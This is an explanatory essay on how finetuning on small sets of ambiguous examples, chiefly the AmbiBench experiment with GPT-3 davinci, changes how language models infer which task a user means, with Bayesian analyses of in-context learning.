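# Finetuning on small sets of ambiguous examples and how it changes the way language models generalize

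## Ambiguous instructions and the ways a model can learn to handle them

People tell a language model what to do by describing the task, giving a few worked examples, or both, and what they provide often fits more than one task. Suppose the owner of an online shop gives a model forty customer emails, files a German complaint under A and an English thank-you note under B, and asks it to file the rest the same way. The owner may want to group the complaints so that someone can answer them first, or to separate the German mail for a colleague who reads German. An English complaint about a broken kettle would go under A in the first case and B in the second, and nothing in the request indicates which the owner wants.

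In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) use the term task ambiguity for cases where the instructions and examples are consistent with more than one task. They found that finetuning (a short period of extra training) on 272 deliberately ambiguous prompts made a model much better at working out which task the user meant, even for tasks absent from the extra training. Finetuning on matching prompts without the ambiguity brought no improvement. 272 prompts is very little data for changing how a model generalizes, meaning how it handles cases its examples don't cover. Other researchers have since used ambiguous training data to see which of two rules a model adopts when the data fits both equally well.

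### Unclear tasks and unclear inputs

A task can be clear even when its input is ambiguous. Tamkin and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which a nurse hands a doctor "her phone", where the task is to say whom "her" refers to. The sentence doesn't contain enough information to decide, and more examples of pronouns matched to people wouldn't help. In the case of the shop, each email is easy to understand but the sorting rule is missing, and one more well-chosen example would supply it.

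People also confuse a third situation with these two. In twenty questions, a player who knows only that the animal can swim can't yet tell whether it is a penguin or a dolphin, but knows exactly what the problem is and what kind of fact would help. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this underspecification and distinguishes it from ambiguity. Other researchers use the two words more or less interchangeably, so it helps to check what a given paper means by them.

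Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, formally define task ambiguity. Let H be the set of all solutions that satisfy the requirements stated in a request, and let H* be the set of solutions the user would accept. The request is ambiguous if H contains everything in H* and at least one other solution. For the shop owner, H includes a filing by complaint and a filing by language, but H* includes only one of them. Under this definition, ambiguity is a property of the request and doesn't depend on what the model knows. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) instead treats the ambiguity of a question with several correct answers as depending partly on the model's knowledge, because a model that can produce only one of those answers has nothing to choose between. The first view is more convenient for task ambiguity because it allows the same prompt to be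 equally ambiguous for every model and for a human, so that only their responses need to be compared.

Kobalczyk and colleagues describe two ways a model can handle an ambiguous instruction. It can guess from past experience, which works well as long as the user wants what most users want. If most shop owners sort by complaint, the model will also sort by complaint for the owner with the German-speaking colleague, who needs piles sorted by language. The model can instead ask the user a question. When all the remaining solutions are equally likely, the best yes-or-no question splits them in half, and here a single question ("Are you sorting by language?") would be enough.

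Models ask for clarification much less often than people would. For *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two annotators read 100 deliberately vague queries, and each chose to ask a question before answering at least 96% of them. Qwen3.5-27B, with no prompt encouraging it to ask, did so about 2% of the time. The annotators saw the complete version of each query next to the vague one, which must have made the missing information easier to spot, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), five models asked for clarification or refused to answer 33.7% of the time when the thing a question referred to was deleted. These cases were probably easier, since a missing referent is easy to notice, yet the models still answered about two in three. In 469 cases a model answered both versions of a question, and deleting the referent changed 97 answers from right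 to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), even research agents that recognized a gap in a query usually stated an assumption and carried on without asking.

So a model mostly commits to a reading, and which reading it commits to depends a great deal on its training.

### Where a model's preferences come from

Pretraining comes first and uses nearly all the data. The model processes trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts each next one, while a learning algorithm gradually adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its predictions. After enough training, the model continues "The capital city of Japan is" with "Tokyo". Finetuning is further training of this model, usually on a much smaller dataset. A few hundred of the shop's emails, each followed by the correct folder, could teach it to file new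 mail without any instruction.

In in-context learning, a model works out a task from the instructions and examples in its prompt. Its weights don't change, so what it learns doesn't carry over to the next prompt. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends with "goodbye" for the model to translate. The paper proposes extending the term to any use of earlier text to predict later text, such as working out that "it" means the trophy in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". This section uses the narrower sense.

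Lampinen and colleagues describe the ability to learn from a prompt as the product of meta-learning, which means training on many small learning problems so that the model gets better at learning new ones. Each pretraining document is a bit like such a problem, since the early part often helps in predicting the rest. Researchers can also set up meta-learning on purpose. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each problem shows the system a few images labelled "yes" or "no" for a new category, then asks about further images. If the correct answers for the further images always go by shape, the system should learn to expect categories to be about shape, and if they always go by colour, it should learn to expect colour.

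Such an expectation is an inductive bias. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces this neutral use of "bias" to Mitchell, whose 1980 paper counts as bias "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond consistency with the training examples. Mitchell argued that a learner needs some bias because many generalizations fit any given set of examples, and the only one that adds nothing to the examples makes no predictions about new cases. In an example from Griffiths and colleagues, two learners are told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid. One might guess that "3,4 -> 5" is also valid, by counting along the number line, while the other might guess "3,4 -> 3", because it shares more characters with the original.

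A model's bias shows most plainly in its default, which is what it does when the prompt doesn't settle the question. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a model two examples of picking a number from a list, in which [2, 5] gives 2 and [4, 3] gives 4. The rule could be "take the even number" or "take the first number". On new lists the model picked the even number 0% of the time. They then changed the second example to [3, 4] gives 4, which rules out "first", and the model picked the even number on 94% of the same new lists. The researchers count the 0% as failure because they had the even number in mind, but a person with only the original two examples might well have taken the first number too. The model could follow either rule, but it had a strong default until one example ruled that default out.

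### Ambiguity that a prompt resolves, and ambiguity that no example resolves

"Finetuning on ambiguous examples" can mean two things, and they teach a model very different lessons.

One kind of training data consists of ambiguous episodes. An ambiguous episode is a single prompt whose first labelled examples fit several tasks and whose later examples settle which one the user means. The shop's mail gives two of them:

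| Email, in order | Episode about complaints | Episode about language |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint in German | A | A |
| Thanks in English | B | B |
| Complaint in English | A | B |
| Thanks in German | B | A |

The two episodes start identically and end with the same email, but their correct final answers are opposite. A model trained on many of both can't do well by always sorting on complaints or always sorting on language, but it can by looking back at the third email. Episodes like these can therefore teach a model to use evidence, and that lesson might carry over to prompts on other subjects. This depends on the training data containing both kinds of episode. If sorting on complaints were correct in every episode, each prompt would still contain the evidence to resolve its ambiguity, but the model could do well on the last email by learning to expect complaints, much as the picture learner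 comes to expect shape.

The other kind is an ambiguous demonstration set, which is a whole finetuning dataset that fits two or more rules or motives. For example, a set might contain five hundred emails, each followed by its folder. The German emails are all complaints and go in folder A, while the English emails are all thank-you notes and go in folder B. A model can file all five hundred correctly by sorting on either language or message type. If it then receives an English complaint, the correct folder depends on the rule, and the model's choice depends on the bias it had before training.

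A bit of probability makes the difference exact. A Bayesian learner weighs every possible task by its prior probability, meaning how plausible the task was beforehand, and by its fit to the examples seen so far. For two rules the calculation is one line:

odds after the data = odds before the data × P(data | complaint rule) / P(data | language rule)

Suppose the learner starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the complaint rule and allows for a 1% chance that any given email is in the wrong folder. The first two emails of an episode are equally probable under both rules, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1. The next email is an English complaint filed under B, which has a probability of 0.01 under the complaint rule and 0.99 under the language rule, so the odds drop to 1 to 33. In the demonstration set, the fraction is 1 for all five hundred emails, so the odds stay at 3 to 1,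 and more emails of the same sort would not change them.

Real networks don't do this calculation during finetuning, and their preferences may well drift even when the data are perfectly balanced between two rules. But they do show the basic effect. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, built a demonstration set of 200 arithmetic problems. Each has two input numbers, the first always two less than the answer and the second always two more, so "add 2 to the first" and "subtract 2 from the second" are both right every time. The test used pairs for which the rules give different answers, such as 17 and 5, where the answer is either 19 or 3. After ordinary finetuning, Llama 3.1 8B applied the first rule on 65.3% of test items and the second on 34.7%. Every answer fit one of the two rules, so the model had learned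 the arithmetic for both but didn't consistently apply either. Its lean towards the first number is hard to interpret. That number was always in Chinese numerals and the second in English words, so the model may have favoured a position, a script, or addition over subtraction.

Some of what a model brings to finetuning is due to chance. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small networks on the same synthetic facts about the positions of cities, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. They then finetuned every network on the same new geometry task, using sets of cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested them on sets that mixed the two. Accuracy on the mixed sets ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although the median network scored 0.89 on the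 kind of problem it was finetuned on. The study used toy networks and measured how well they extend a task, which is less specific than measuring which of two named rules they choose. But the finetuning data can't explain the spread in accuracy, because it was the same for every network.

Researchers can also change the bias on purpose through midtraining, which trains a model on ordinary-looking documents after pretraining and before finetuning on conversations or tasks. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that models with different midtraining learned opposite motives from the same set of ambiguous demonstrations.

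The 2022 finding is about episodes, and it's unclear whether finetuning on them really shifts how a model chooses between tasks. If it does, the cause could be the ambiguity or just practice with this sort of prompt. The held-out tasks in that study looked a lot like the training tasks, so it's unclear how far the improvement reaches. It's also unclear how long the improvement lasts once someone trains the model on something else. A finetuning set may also give a model an unintended default, because one answer was more common in the data, or produce side effects, which are changes in behaviour outside the domain that the data cover.

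## The AmbiBench experiment: 272 ambiguous examples

Tamkin and colleagues ran their finetuning experiment on davinci, the largest model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. It has 175 billion parameters (weights) and was not specially trained to follow instructions. OpenAI already offered better models in 2022, and davinci is very weak by current standards. The researchers built a test called AmbiBench to measure how well davinci and other models work out an ambiguous task. They kept the test as simple as possible so they could control exactly how ambiguous each prompt was.

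### Six tasks in three pairs

In every AmbiBench task, the model labels short sentences X or Y according to one feature. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor place, and either could determine the label. The six features come in three pairs, and a program writes the sentences for each pair by filling in a template.

| Pair | Template (italics mark what varies) | What may decide the letter |
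|---|---|---|
| Subject and location | The *subject* is in the *place*. | Human or animal; indoors or outdoors |
| Religious leader and pronoun | *She/He* is in the *indoor place* with the *leader*. | Religious or secular leader; "she" or "he" |
| Proper noun and negation | *Person* *is/is not* in the *indoor place*. | Famous name or just a profession; negated or not |

Each slot draws on short lists, such as ten animals, ten professions and ten religious leaders. The names include Serena Williams and Hermione Granger. The first two templates can each produce 400 sentences, and the last can produce 2,000. The researchers avoided features such as capital letters and full stops, which people see easily but models may not represent well.

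A prompt opens with an instruction. The informative version names the feature, as in "Output 'X' if the sentence contains a proper noun and 'Y' otherwise". The uninformative version replaces the feature with "[category withheld]". Labelled sentences follow in one of two layouts, with an arrow before each letter or with sentences marked Q and letters marked A. Small changes in layout can affect a model's answers, so the researchers averaged results over both. They also randomized the letters, so X might mean "outdoors" in one prompt and "indoors" in the next.

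One AmbiBench prompt does not name the category and begins with these six sentences. The last two columns show the answers under two of the possible rules.

| Sentence | Correct letter | If X means "animal" | If X means "outdoors" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The photographer is in the restaurant. | Y | Y | Y |
| The mountain lion is in the river. | X | X | X |
| The hiker is in the cave. | X | Y | X |
| The butterfly is in the grocery store. | Y | X | Y |
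| The surveyor is in the river. | X | Y | X |
| The boar is in the prairie. | X | X | X |

Four rules are possible at the start, because X could mean human, animal, indoors or outdoors. The photographer is a human indoors and gets a Y, which rules out "human" and "indoors". The mountain lion is an animal outdoors, so its X fits both remaining rules. The hiker in the third sentence is a human outdoors and also gets an X, which resolves the ambiguity by leaving only "outdoors". A careful reader should make no mistakes from the butterfly to the end of the twenty-sentence prompt.

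Most prompts stop being ambiguous within a few sentences. The program in effect flips a coin for each feature of each sentence, so every sentence after the first has an even chance of separating the two remaining rules. The probability that a prompt is still ambiguous after n sentences is (1/2)^(n−1), which is 1 in 16 after five sentences and about 1 in 500,000 after twenty.

By the same reasoning, the best possible score comes from a learner that knows the four rules and weighs them perfectly. It gets the nth letter right with probability 1 − (1/2)^n, which is 50% for the first sentence, 75% for the second, 87.5% for the third and about 97% for the fifth. Tamkin and colleagues used a slightly weaker baseline, a "Bayesian oracle" that guesses at random until the examples settle the task and is perfect afterwards. It therefore guesses even on sentences like the one about the mountain lion,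 where both remaining rules give the same letter.

### How people and models did without extra training

The human participants were online workers from the recruitment site Prolific, who earned $12 to $13 an hour. They saw the same text as the models and typed their answers. For the test with twenty sentences, the researchers recruited 96 people, 16 for each feature. Each person worked through one prompt and saw the correct letter after every answer. The comparison with models isn't perfectly even, because only the human participants got a note warning that the pattern might not be obvious at first. The researchers added it after some people quit pilot runs in confusion. On the other hand, unlike models, people can get tired or distracted over twenty sentences.

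The researchers tested several plain language models, which had learned only to predict text. These were OpenAI's ada, babbage, curie and davinci, from smallest to largest, and AI21's J1-Jumbo, which has 178 billion parameters. They also tested T0++ and, in a later version of the paper, Flan-T5. Both have 11 billion parameters, and their developers had finetuned them on large collections of task instructions. Finally, the researchers tested versions of OpenAI's models with extra training on human feedback, of which text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were the best.

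"Human feedback" covers two different methods here. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarizes OpenAI's account of the training. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by ordinary finetuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. For text-davinci-003 it used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training reinforces the ones that score well. In the abstract on the website of ICLR, the machine learning conference that accepted their paper for 2023, Tamkin and colleagues credit reinforcement learning for the strong results. In the paper itself they mention only "human feedback data", which is more accurate, because text-davinci-002 was trained without reinforcement learning. It learned by imitating good examples, much as davinci would in the finetuning experiment.

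One test measured how well people and models use an instruction. Each prompt began with two labelled sentences that fit both rules, such as a hawk in a canyon (X) and a director in a museum (Y). The next sentence, such as a hiker in a meadow, had a different letter under each rule, so only the instruction could show which letter was correct. Each model answered 720 such prompts with the informative instruction and 720 with the category withheld.

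With the category withheld, nobody could know the answer, so people and many of the models scored about 50%. Some plain models did worse because they answered with other letters, such as Z. People, however, got every negation prompt right. The test had 51 participants for six features, so only eight or nine people can have seen the negation prompts, but the chance that eight people would all guess correctly is 1 in 256. The researchers suggest that people have an inductive bias towards treating negation as important, which the models lacked. Such a bias helps only when it matches the task. Someone who always sorts by negation would get every proper-noun prompt wrong, because those prompts use the same sentences and the two rules give different answers for the last one.

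With the informative instruction, people scored 100% on every feature but one, and text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 scored almost as high. All the other models did poorly, even though the instruction specified what to look for. These included very large models without human feedback training (davinci and J1-Jumbo) and smaller models with it, so neither size nor feedback training was enough on its own.

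In the other main test, the researchers always withheld the category, and the model had to infer the task from up to twenty labelled sentences. OpenAI's models and J1-Jumbo process text only from left to right, so the researchers could give them a whole prompt at once and check the probability of the correct letter at each of the twenty positions. They again used 720 prompts per model and report the results as curves, without a table of accuracies.

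Text-davinci-002 did significantly better than the human participants, who did about as well as J1-Jumbo and curie. Those two models beat OpenAI's other plain models, including davinci, which is 26 times the size of curie. Feedback training made curie worse and davinci much better. Flan-T5 and T0++ did worse than these, and T0++ often answered with a noun when the prompt used the arrow layout. Every model scored well below the Bayesian oracle. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the best result "superhuman", since their participants were one sample of people who may have lost concentration.

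The weak scores didn't come from misunderstanding the format, since even the smallest models were answering with X or Y by the end of the twenty sentences. The phrase "category withheld" doesn't seem to have confused the models either. When the researchers replaced it with the made-up word "wug" for davinci and text-davinci-002, the scores stayed the same.

### Finetuning davinci on ambiguous episodes

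It was unclear why text-davinci-002 did so well, because OpenAI described training it to follow instructions and didn't mention resolving ambiguity. But OpenAI had also reported that some of the training prompts contained an instruction together with a few worked examples. If some of those instructions were ambiguous, the model could have learned to use the examples to resolve them. OpenAI never released the data, so the researchers couldn't check this directly. Instead, they gave davinci some training of this kind to see whether it would catch up with text-davinci-002.

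The researchers finetuned davinci on the four tasks from two of the pairs and tested it on the two tasks from the remaining pair. They did this three times, holding out a different pair each time. For example, the model tested on proper nouns and negation was finetuned only on subjects, locations, leaders and pronouns.

Each training run used 68 examples per task, or 272 in total. An "example" is a whole prompt containing between 4 and 20 labelled sentences, so the 272 prompts contain roughly 3,300 sentences. The paper describes the 68 as two prompts for each length from 4 to 20, which comes to only 34, so the figure probably counts each layout separately. Each prompt used a fresh sample of sentences, and the model had to infer the category.

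As in the shop's two episodes, the two features in a pair determine the letter equally often, and nearly every prompt contains enough evidence to tell which one does in that prompt. If the features vary as randomly as in the test prompts, only about four of the 272 prompts would stay ambiguous to the end, and most of those would be among the shortest.

The researchers used OpenAI's finetuning service with a batch size of 1, so the weights changed after every prompt. The learning rate multiplier, which scales the size of each change, was 0.1. The prompt loss weight was also 0.1, so errors in predicting the text of the prompt counted a tenth as much as errors in the answer. They don't give the number of passes over the data, but one pass would have cost less than three dollars at the price of $30 per million tokens that OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists for training davinci.

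They then tested each finetuned model on 240 prompts from the unfamiliar pair. In all three runs, the finetuned model matched text-davinci-002 and seemed to do better over the first eight sentences, though it remained below the oracle. The early sentences are the most informative part of the curve because they provide the evidence for the rule. After eight sentences, only 1 prompt in 128 is still ambiguous, so the later positions mostly measure whether a model keeps applying a rule that the examples have already settled. The lead over text-davinci-002 is less certain than the improvement over the original davinci. With 240 prompts, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

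To check whether davinci had merely become used to short sentences and the letters X and Y, the researchers finetuned it on control prompts from the same templates, in which only one feature varied within each prompt. If location decided the letter, one control prompt might have a boar, a worm and a hawk in various indoor and outdoor places, but never a firefighter, while another might have only humans. Across the whole dataset, the control model saw the same range of sentences and got the same kind of practice with the format, but it didn't improve at all on the unfamiliar tasks.

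This is a good control because it removes the competition between two features and changes almost nothing else. It makes familiarity with the format a poor explanation, and the researchers conclude that ambiguity is crucial. The control prompts never require a choice between features, and the next section discusses this. The researchers' explanation of text-davinci-002's ability has weaker support. The experiment shows that a few hundred ambiguous prompts could have produced that ability, but text-davinci-002's training data differed from davinci's in many other ways, any of which might have helped.

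### Doing the task without being able to name it

A user who gives a model an ambiguous request might want to ask which task the model has settled on. After the twenty labelled sentences, the researchers asked text-davinci-002 what the withheld category was. They asked text-davinci-003 for its "best guess", because it tended to answer the plainer question by saying it needed more context. They collected ten answers per task for each layout and sorted them by hand.

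Both models sometimes gave the right category, especially for religious leaders and proper nouns, but they did poorly on the other four. Some wrong answers named a different feature, such as "animals" when the letter depended on outdoor locations. Others only repeated that the category was withheld. Text-davinci-002 could name the task only in the question-and-answer layout, and in preliminary trials the other models couldn't name it at all. Ten or twenty answers per task is a small sample, and a different question might have worked better. Still, these two models did best at the tasks themselves.

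*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) later found a similar gap under more favourable conditions. It tested whether versions of GPT-3 could identify the rule behind their own classifications. When the rule was that a text does not contain a certain word, one version chose the right description from several options 16.5% of the time, and finetuning raised this to 91.7%. Putting the rule into words was harder. When the rule was about whether a text contained the word "broke", a finetuned model answered that "broke" was the fourth word and not capitalised. This explanation identified the right word but gave the wrong rule, so it would mislead a user who relied on it.

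Such a model may have no rule of the kind the researchers had in mind. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), some models learned logical rules from examples about as accurately as human participants. The researchers caution that a model could reach this accuracy with rough heuristics. It could also have a logical rule that it can't state, just as people can pick up a pattern without being able to explain it. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model is using heuristics or a rule it can't state.

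Measurements of a model's internals may sometimes be more informative than its answers. Yang and colleagues measured the activity of internal components they call lexical task heads while the model processed their number-picking prompt, whose examples fit both "the even number" and "the first number". Compared with a clear prompt, the ambiguous one weakened the signals for picking the even number and activated the components for picking the first, which is the rule the model's behaviour suggested. Nobody appears to have made this measurement on davinci before and after finetuning on ambiguous episodes. It would have helped to show whether the training changed how the model chooses between tasks.

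### Two candidate features, shared templates and one base model

The finetuning result comes from a very simple kind of ambiguity, in which exactly two features could decide the letter in each episode and one of them does. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a real request may leave many more possibilities open, perhaps infinitely many. With sixteen equally likely features, even a perfect learner would need about four well-chosen sentences to find the right one, while one is enough in AmbiBench. The experiment neither trained nor tested the models on keeping track of so many possibilities.

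The unfamiliar tasks also had a lot in common with the training tasks. They used the same letters and layouts, and some of the same words. All three templates draw on one list of indoor places, and the professions in the subject-and-location sentences also appear in the sentences about proper nouns. More importantly, the structure of the problem never changes. A model could do well by learning that two things vary and that it should find the one that goes with the letter. That would be more than memorizing the training features, but narrower than the "generalized capacity" to handle ambiguity that the researchers hope for. They did try a more realistic case, about setting up cloud storage, but only with text-davinci-002 and without finetuning.

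The researchers finetuned only davinci, which had done worse than the much smaller curie and so had unusual room to improve. The same 272 prompts might have helped curie less, and text-davinci-002 less still. The result is somewhat less likely to be a fluke because all three runs produced it, each with different training tasks. But the researchers don't report repeating any run with a fresh set of prompts.

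Nobody appears to have published a replication of the finetuning result on a model from 2025 or 2026. The experiment can't be repeated exactly, because OpenAI shut down davinci, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, along with their finetuned versions, on January 4, 2024. In its *GPT-4 API general availability* announcement, OpenAI told owners of the finetuned versions to finetune newer models instead. The researchers published their code and data, so anyone could try the experiment on a current model with downloadable weights.

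*CLAMBER* (2024), which tests whether models recognize ambiguous requests and ask about them, includes 1,200 items based on AmbiBench's three sentence types. It rewrites the prompts and adds clarifying questions, but doesn't repeat the finetuning.

Ambiguous examples still affect much newer models. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) gave models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters a few pairs, such as a country and a sport, and tested whether they could complete another pair of the same kind. In some prompts the pairs fit several relations, while in others they clearly indicated one. Both models were more accurate with the clear pairs, and the gap generally grew as the number of pairs rose from two to eight. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since even a perfect learner does worse when the examples leave the rule open. The results therefore don't show that these models use evidence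 badly, as davinci did, or that finetuning on ambiguous episodes would help them. The newer models may already have learned from their ordinary training what davinci had to learn from 272 prompts.

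## Why ambiguity in the training examples matters

Both versions of Davinci's finetuning used the same letters, layouts and sentence templates, but only the ambiguous prompts helped it with unfamiliar tasks. The most likely reason is that to do well on an ambiguous prompt, a model has to use the earlier letters to find out which feature counts, while it can do very well on a control prompt without doing so.

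### What training on episodes rewards

Write an episode as an instruction u, sentences x1 to xN and their letters y1 to yN. Before each letter, the model has the instruction, the earlier sentences with their letters, and the new sentence. The loss adds up how badly it predicts each letter:

loss on one episode = − [log p(y1 | u, x1) + log p(y2 | u, x1, y1, x2) + … + log p(yN | u, x1, y1, …, xN)]

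With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. The loss is zero if the correct letter has a probability of 1, one bit if it has a probability of 1/2 and two bits if it has a probability of 1/4. The training objective is the average of this loss over many episodes, each with a task picked at random from the training tasks.

To see which predictions minimize it, take all the episodes that are identical up to the next unlabelled sentence. The model can't tell them apart, so it has to give X the same probability p in all of them. If X is correct in a fraction q of these episodes, the average loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest when p equals q. And q is exactly what a Bayesian learner would calculate:

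q = sum over tasks of P(task | episode so far) × P(next letter is X | task, next sentence)

A model can approach Bayesian predictions by learning to predict letters, without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) derived this result for sequences in general. It requires a network that can represent the Bayesian predictions and training that reaches the minimum loss, as *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains. Small networks trained on coin flips and similar data have come very close to Bayesian predictions. Language models can fall well short. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) found that a model finetuned on true answers agreed with an ideal Bayesian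 learner only 69% of the time.

One reason not to rely too heavily on this result for AmbiBench is that 272 prompts are very few. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) points out that the model with the lowest possible loss on a finite dataset reproduces the frequencies in that dataset. Hardly any two of the 272 prompts can share more than their first sentence, so such a model would have memorized the letters. Davinci did well on new prompts, so it must have learned more than the letters.

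The other reason is that the theoretical result covers only the training tasks. It explains what the training rewards, but not how the model transfers to new tasks. A perfect Bayesian learner whose only hypotheses are subject, location, religious leader and pronoun gives negation a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. The finetuned davinci still did well on negation, so it must have either learned something broader than its four training tasks or already had some of what it needed.

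### Two features and four possible rules

The first labelled sentence in an AmbiBench prompt leaves two of the four possible rules, and both still fit after n labelled sentences with probability 2^−(n−1). A full Bayesian learner gets the next letter wrong only if both rules still fit, they give different letters for the new sentence, and the learner guesses the wrong one. This happens with probability 2^−(n−1) × 1/2 × 1/2 = 2^−(n+1), so the learner is right with probability 1 − 2^−(n+1). The AmbiBench oracle, which guesses at random until the examples leave only one rule, is right with probability 1 − 2^−n.

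The table adds two cruder strategies for comparison. One always relies on the same feature, such as the subject, and uses the first sentence only to work out which letter means "animal". The other looks for an earlier sentence with the same combination of features, such as an animal outdoors, and copies its letter, or guesses if there isn't one.

| Labelled sentences seen | Full Bayesian learner | Guesses until the rule is settled | Always uses one feature | Copies a matching sentence |
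|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 75% | 75% | 71.9% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 87.5% | 75% | 78.9% |
| 4 | 96.9% | 93.8% | 75% | 84.2% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 96.9% | 75% | 88.1% |

The oracle is always one sentence behind the full Bayesian learner. Over a prompt of twenty sentences, the full learner makes one mistake on average and the oracle makes one and a half. The models in the study were therefore a little further from the best possible performance than from the oracle's.

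The one-feature strategy starts out as well as the Bayesian learner but never improves, because it is always right in half the episodes and no better than chance in the rest. Training penalizes this heavily. Four equally likely rules amount to two bits of uncertainty, so an ideal learner loses about two bits over an episode of any length. A one-feature learner loses one bit on the first letter and then, even if it gives its preferred answer a well-calibrated probability of 75%, an average of about 0.81 bits on each later letter, or about 16.4 bits in total over twenty letters. The only way to avoid most of that loss is to use the earlier letters to choose the feature.

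In the actual finetuning, errors in the text of the prompt counted a tenth as much as errors in the answer. If the "answer" was the last letter of each prompt, which seems likely, this weighting concentrates the training on that letter without changing which predictions are best. By then the earlier sentences would have settled the rule in about 264 of the 272 prompts. So the finetuning mostly trained davinci to use evidence already in the prompt, with very little training in guessing well when that evidence was missing.

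### Why the control prompts don't have this effect

Suppose a control prompt has a hiker in a cave (labeled X), a surveyor in a house (labeled Y) and then a critic in a meadow. Everyone is human and only the location varies systematically, so a model can tell that location is the relevant feature without seeing the labels. It needs one label to learn whether X means indoors or outdoors, and can then predict all the others. The ideal loss is therefore about one bit for the whole prompt.

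The control model can label its training examples correctly by giving the new sentence the same letter as the first if they are of the same kind, and the other letter if they aren't. On a test prompt where both features vary, this strategy gives no answer for a sentence that matches the first in one feature and differs in the other, and only such sentences distinguish between the rules. The control model was trained to detect a difference, but not to determine which of two differences mattered.

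Both features therefore have to vary independently. If every animal were outdoors and every human indoors, a model could use either feature without making a mistake, as in an ambiguous demonstration set.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Davinci could already learn from examples in a prompt before finetuning, though not very well in this case. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose that this ability comes from ordinary text. A short biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that recognizes the beginning of a biography can predict the rest better. Similarly, a model given the examples "Einstein was German" and "Gandhi was Indian" can recognize the pattern and continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". On this account, the model weighs the hidden "concepts"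 that might have produced the text and predicts accordingly, which is the same calculation as the sum over tasks above.

The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, such a predictor reaches the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows. The main assumption is that each example reveals more about the concept than the unnatural jumps between examples obscure. They then trained small networks from scratch on 1,000 artificial documents, totaling about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. These networks learned from examples in a prompt, but when all the training documents came from a single concept, extra examples no longer helped. This closely parallels the AmbiBench control, because in both cases the training text contained plenty to predict but no choice that earlier examples could help settle.

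In another of their tests, however, the networks failed on prompts built from concepts that were absent from training, whereas davinci succeeded with features that were absent from its finetuning. This may be because davinci's pretraining data mentioned religious leaders and used negation many times, while the small networks had been trained on nothing beyond their five concepts. If so, finetuning only had to teach davinci how to choose between features it had already learned.

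Jiang (2023), in *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, extends the account to other kinds of text and quantifies ambiguity. A message has ambiguity ε if a reader can identify the writer's intention with probability at least 1 − ε. Jiang argues that two independent messages with the same intention, with ambiguities ε1 and ε2, have a combined ambiguity of ε1 × ε2, so two sentences that are each 50% ambiguous would be 25% ambiguous together. In AmbiBench this is true only on average. A bear in a cave followed by a duck in a canyon leaves the ambiguity at 50%, while a bear in a cave followed by a hiker in a cave reduces it to zero. The multiplication works when different examples are open to different misreadings, but adding examples that are all open to the same misreading doesn't reduce the ambiguity.

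### Objections to the Bayesian account

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, conclude that it is not. Their test is based on the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner has when the order of the examples doesn't matter. Suppose a model has seen a drug's results for 50 patients and must predict the result for the next one. It could predict immediately, or it could first generate results for more patients, add them to its prompt and then predict. The generated results contain no new information, so the second prediction, averaged over many repetitions, should match the first.

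The researchers tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. Most models passed with 50 simulated coin flips in the prompt and 25 more invented by the model, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Models failed more often when they invented 100 flips. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a task about symptoms and diseases in ordinary words. In some models, uncertainty also fell too slowly as the number of real examples grew. The largest GPT-3 model, the size of davinci, was one of the two closest to Bayesian behaviour on coin flips. The researchers suggest that later training to follow instructions may have made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worse at this.

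*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025), which also used coin flips, offers a partial defence. It found that models broadly update as Bayes' rule requires, but often from a poor starting point, such as an expectation that the coin favours one side. The two findings are compatible, because a model can respond sensibly to real flips and still drift when it has to build on flips it made up.

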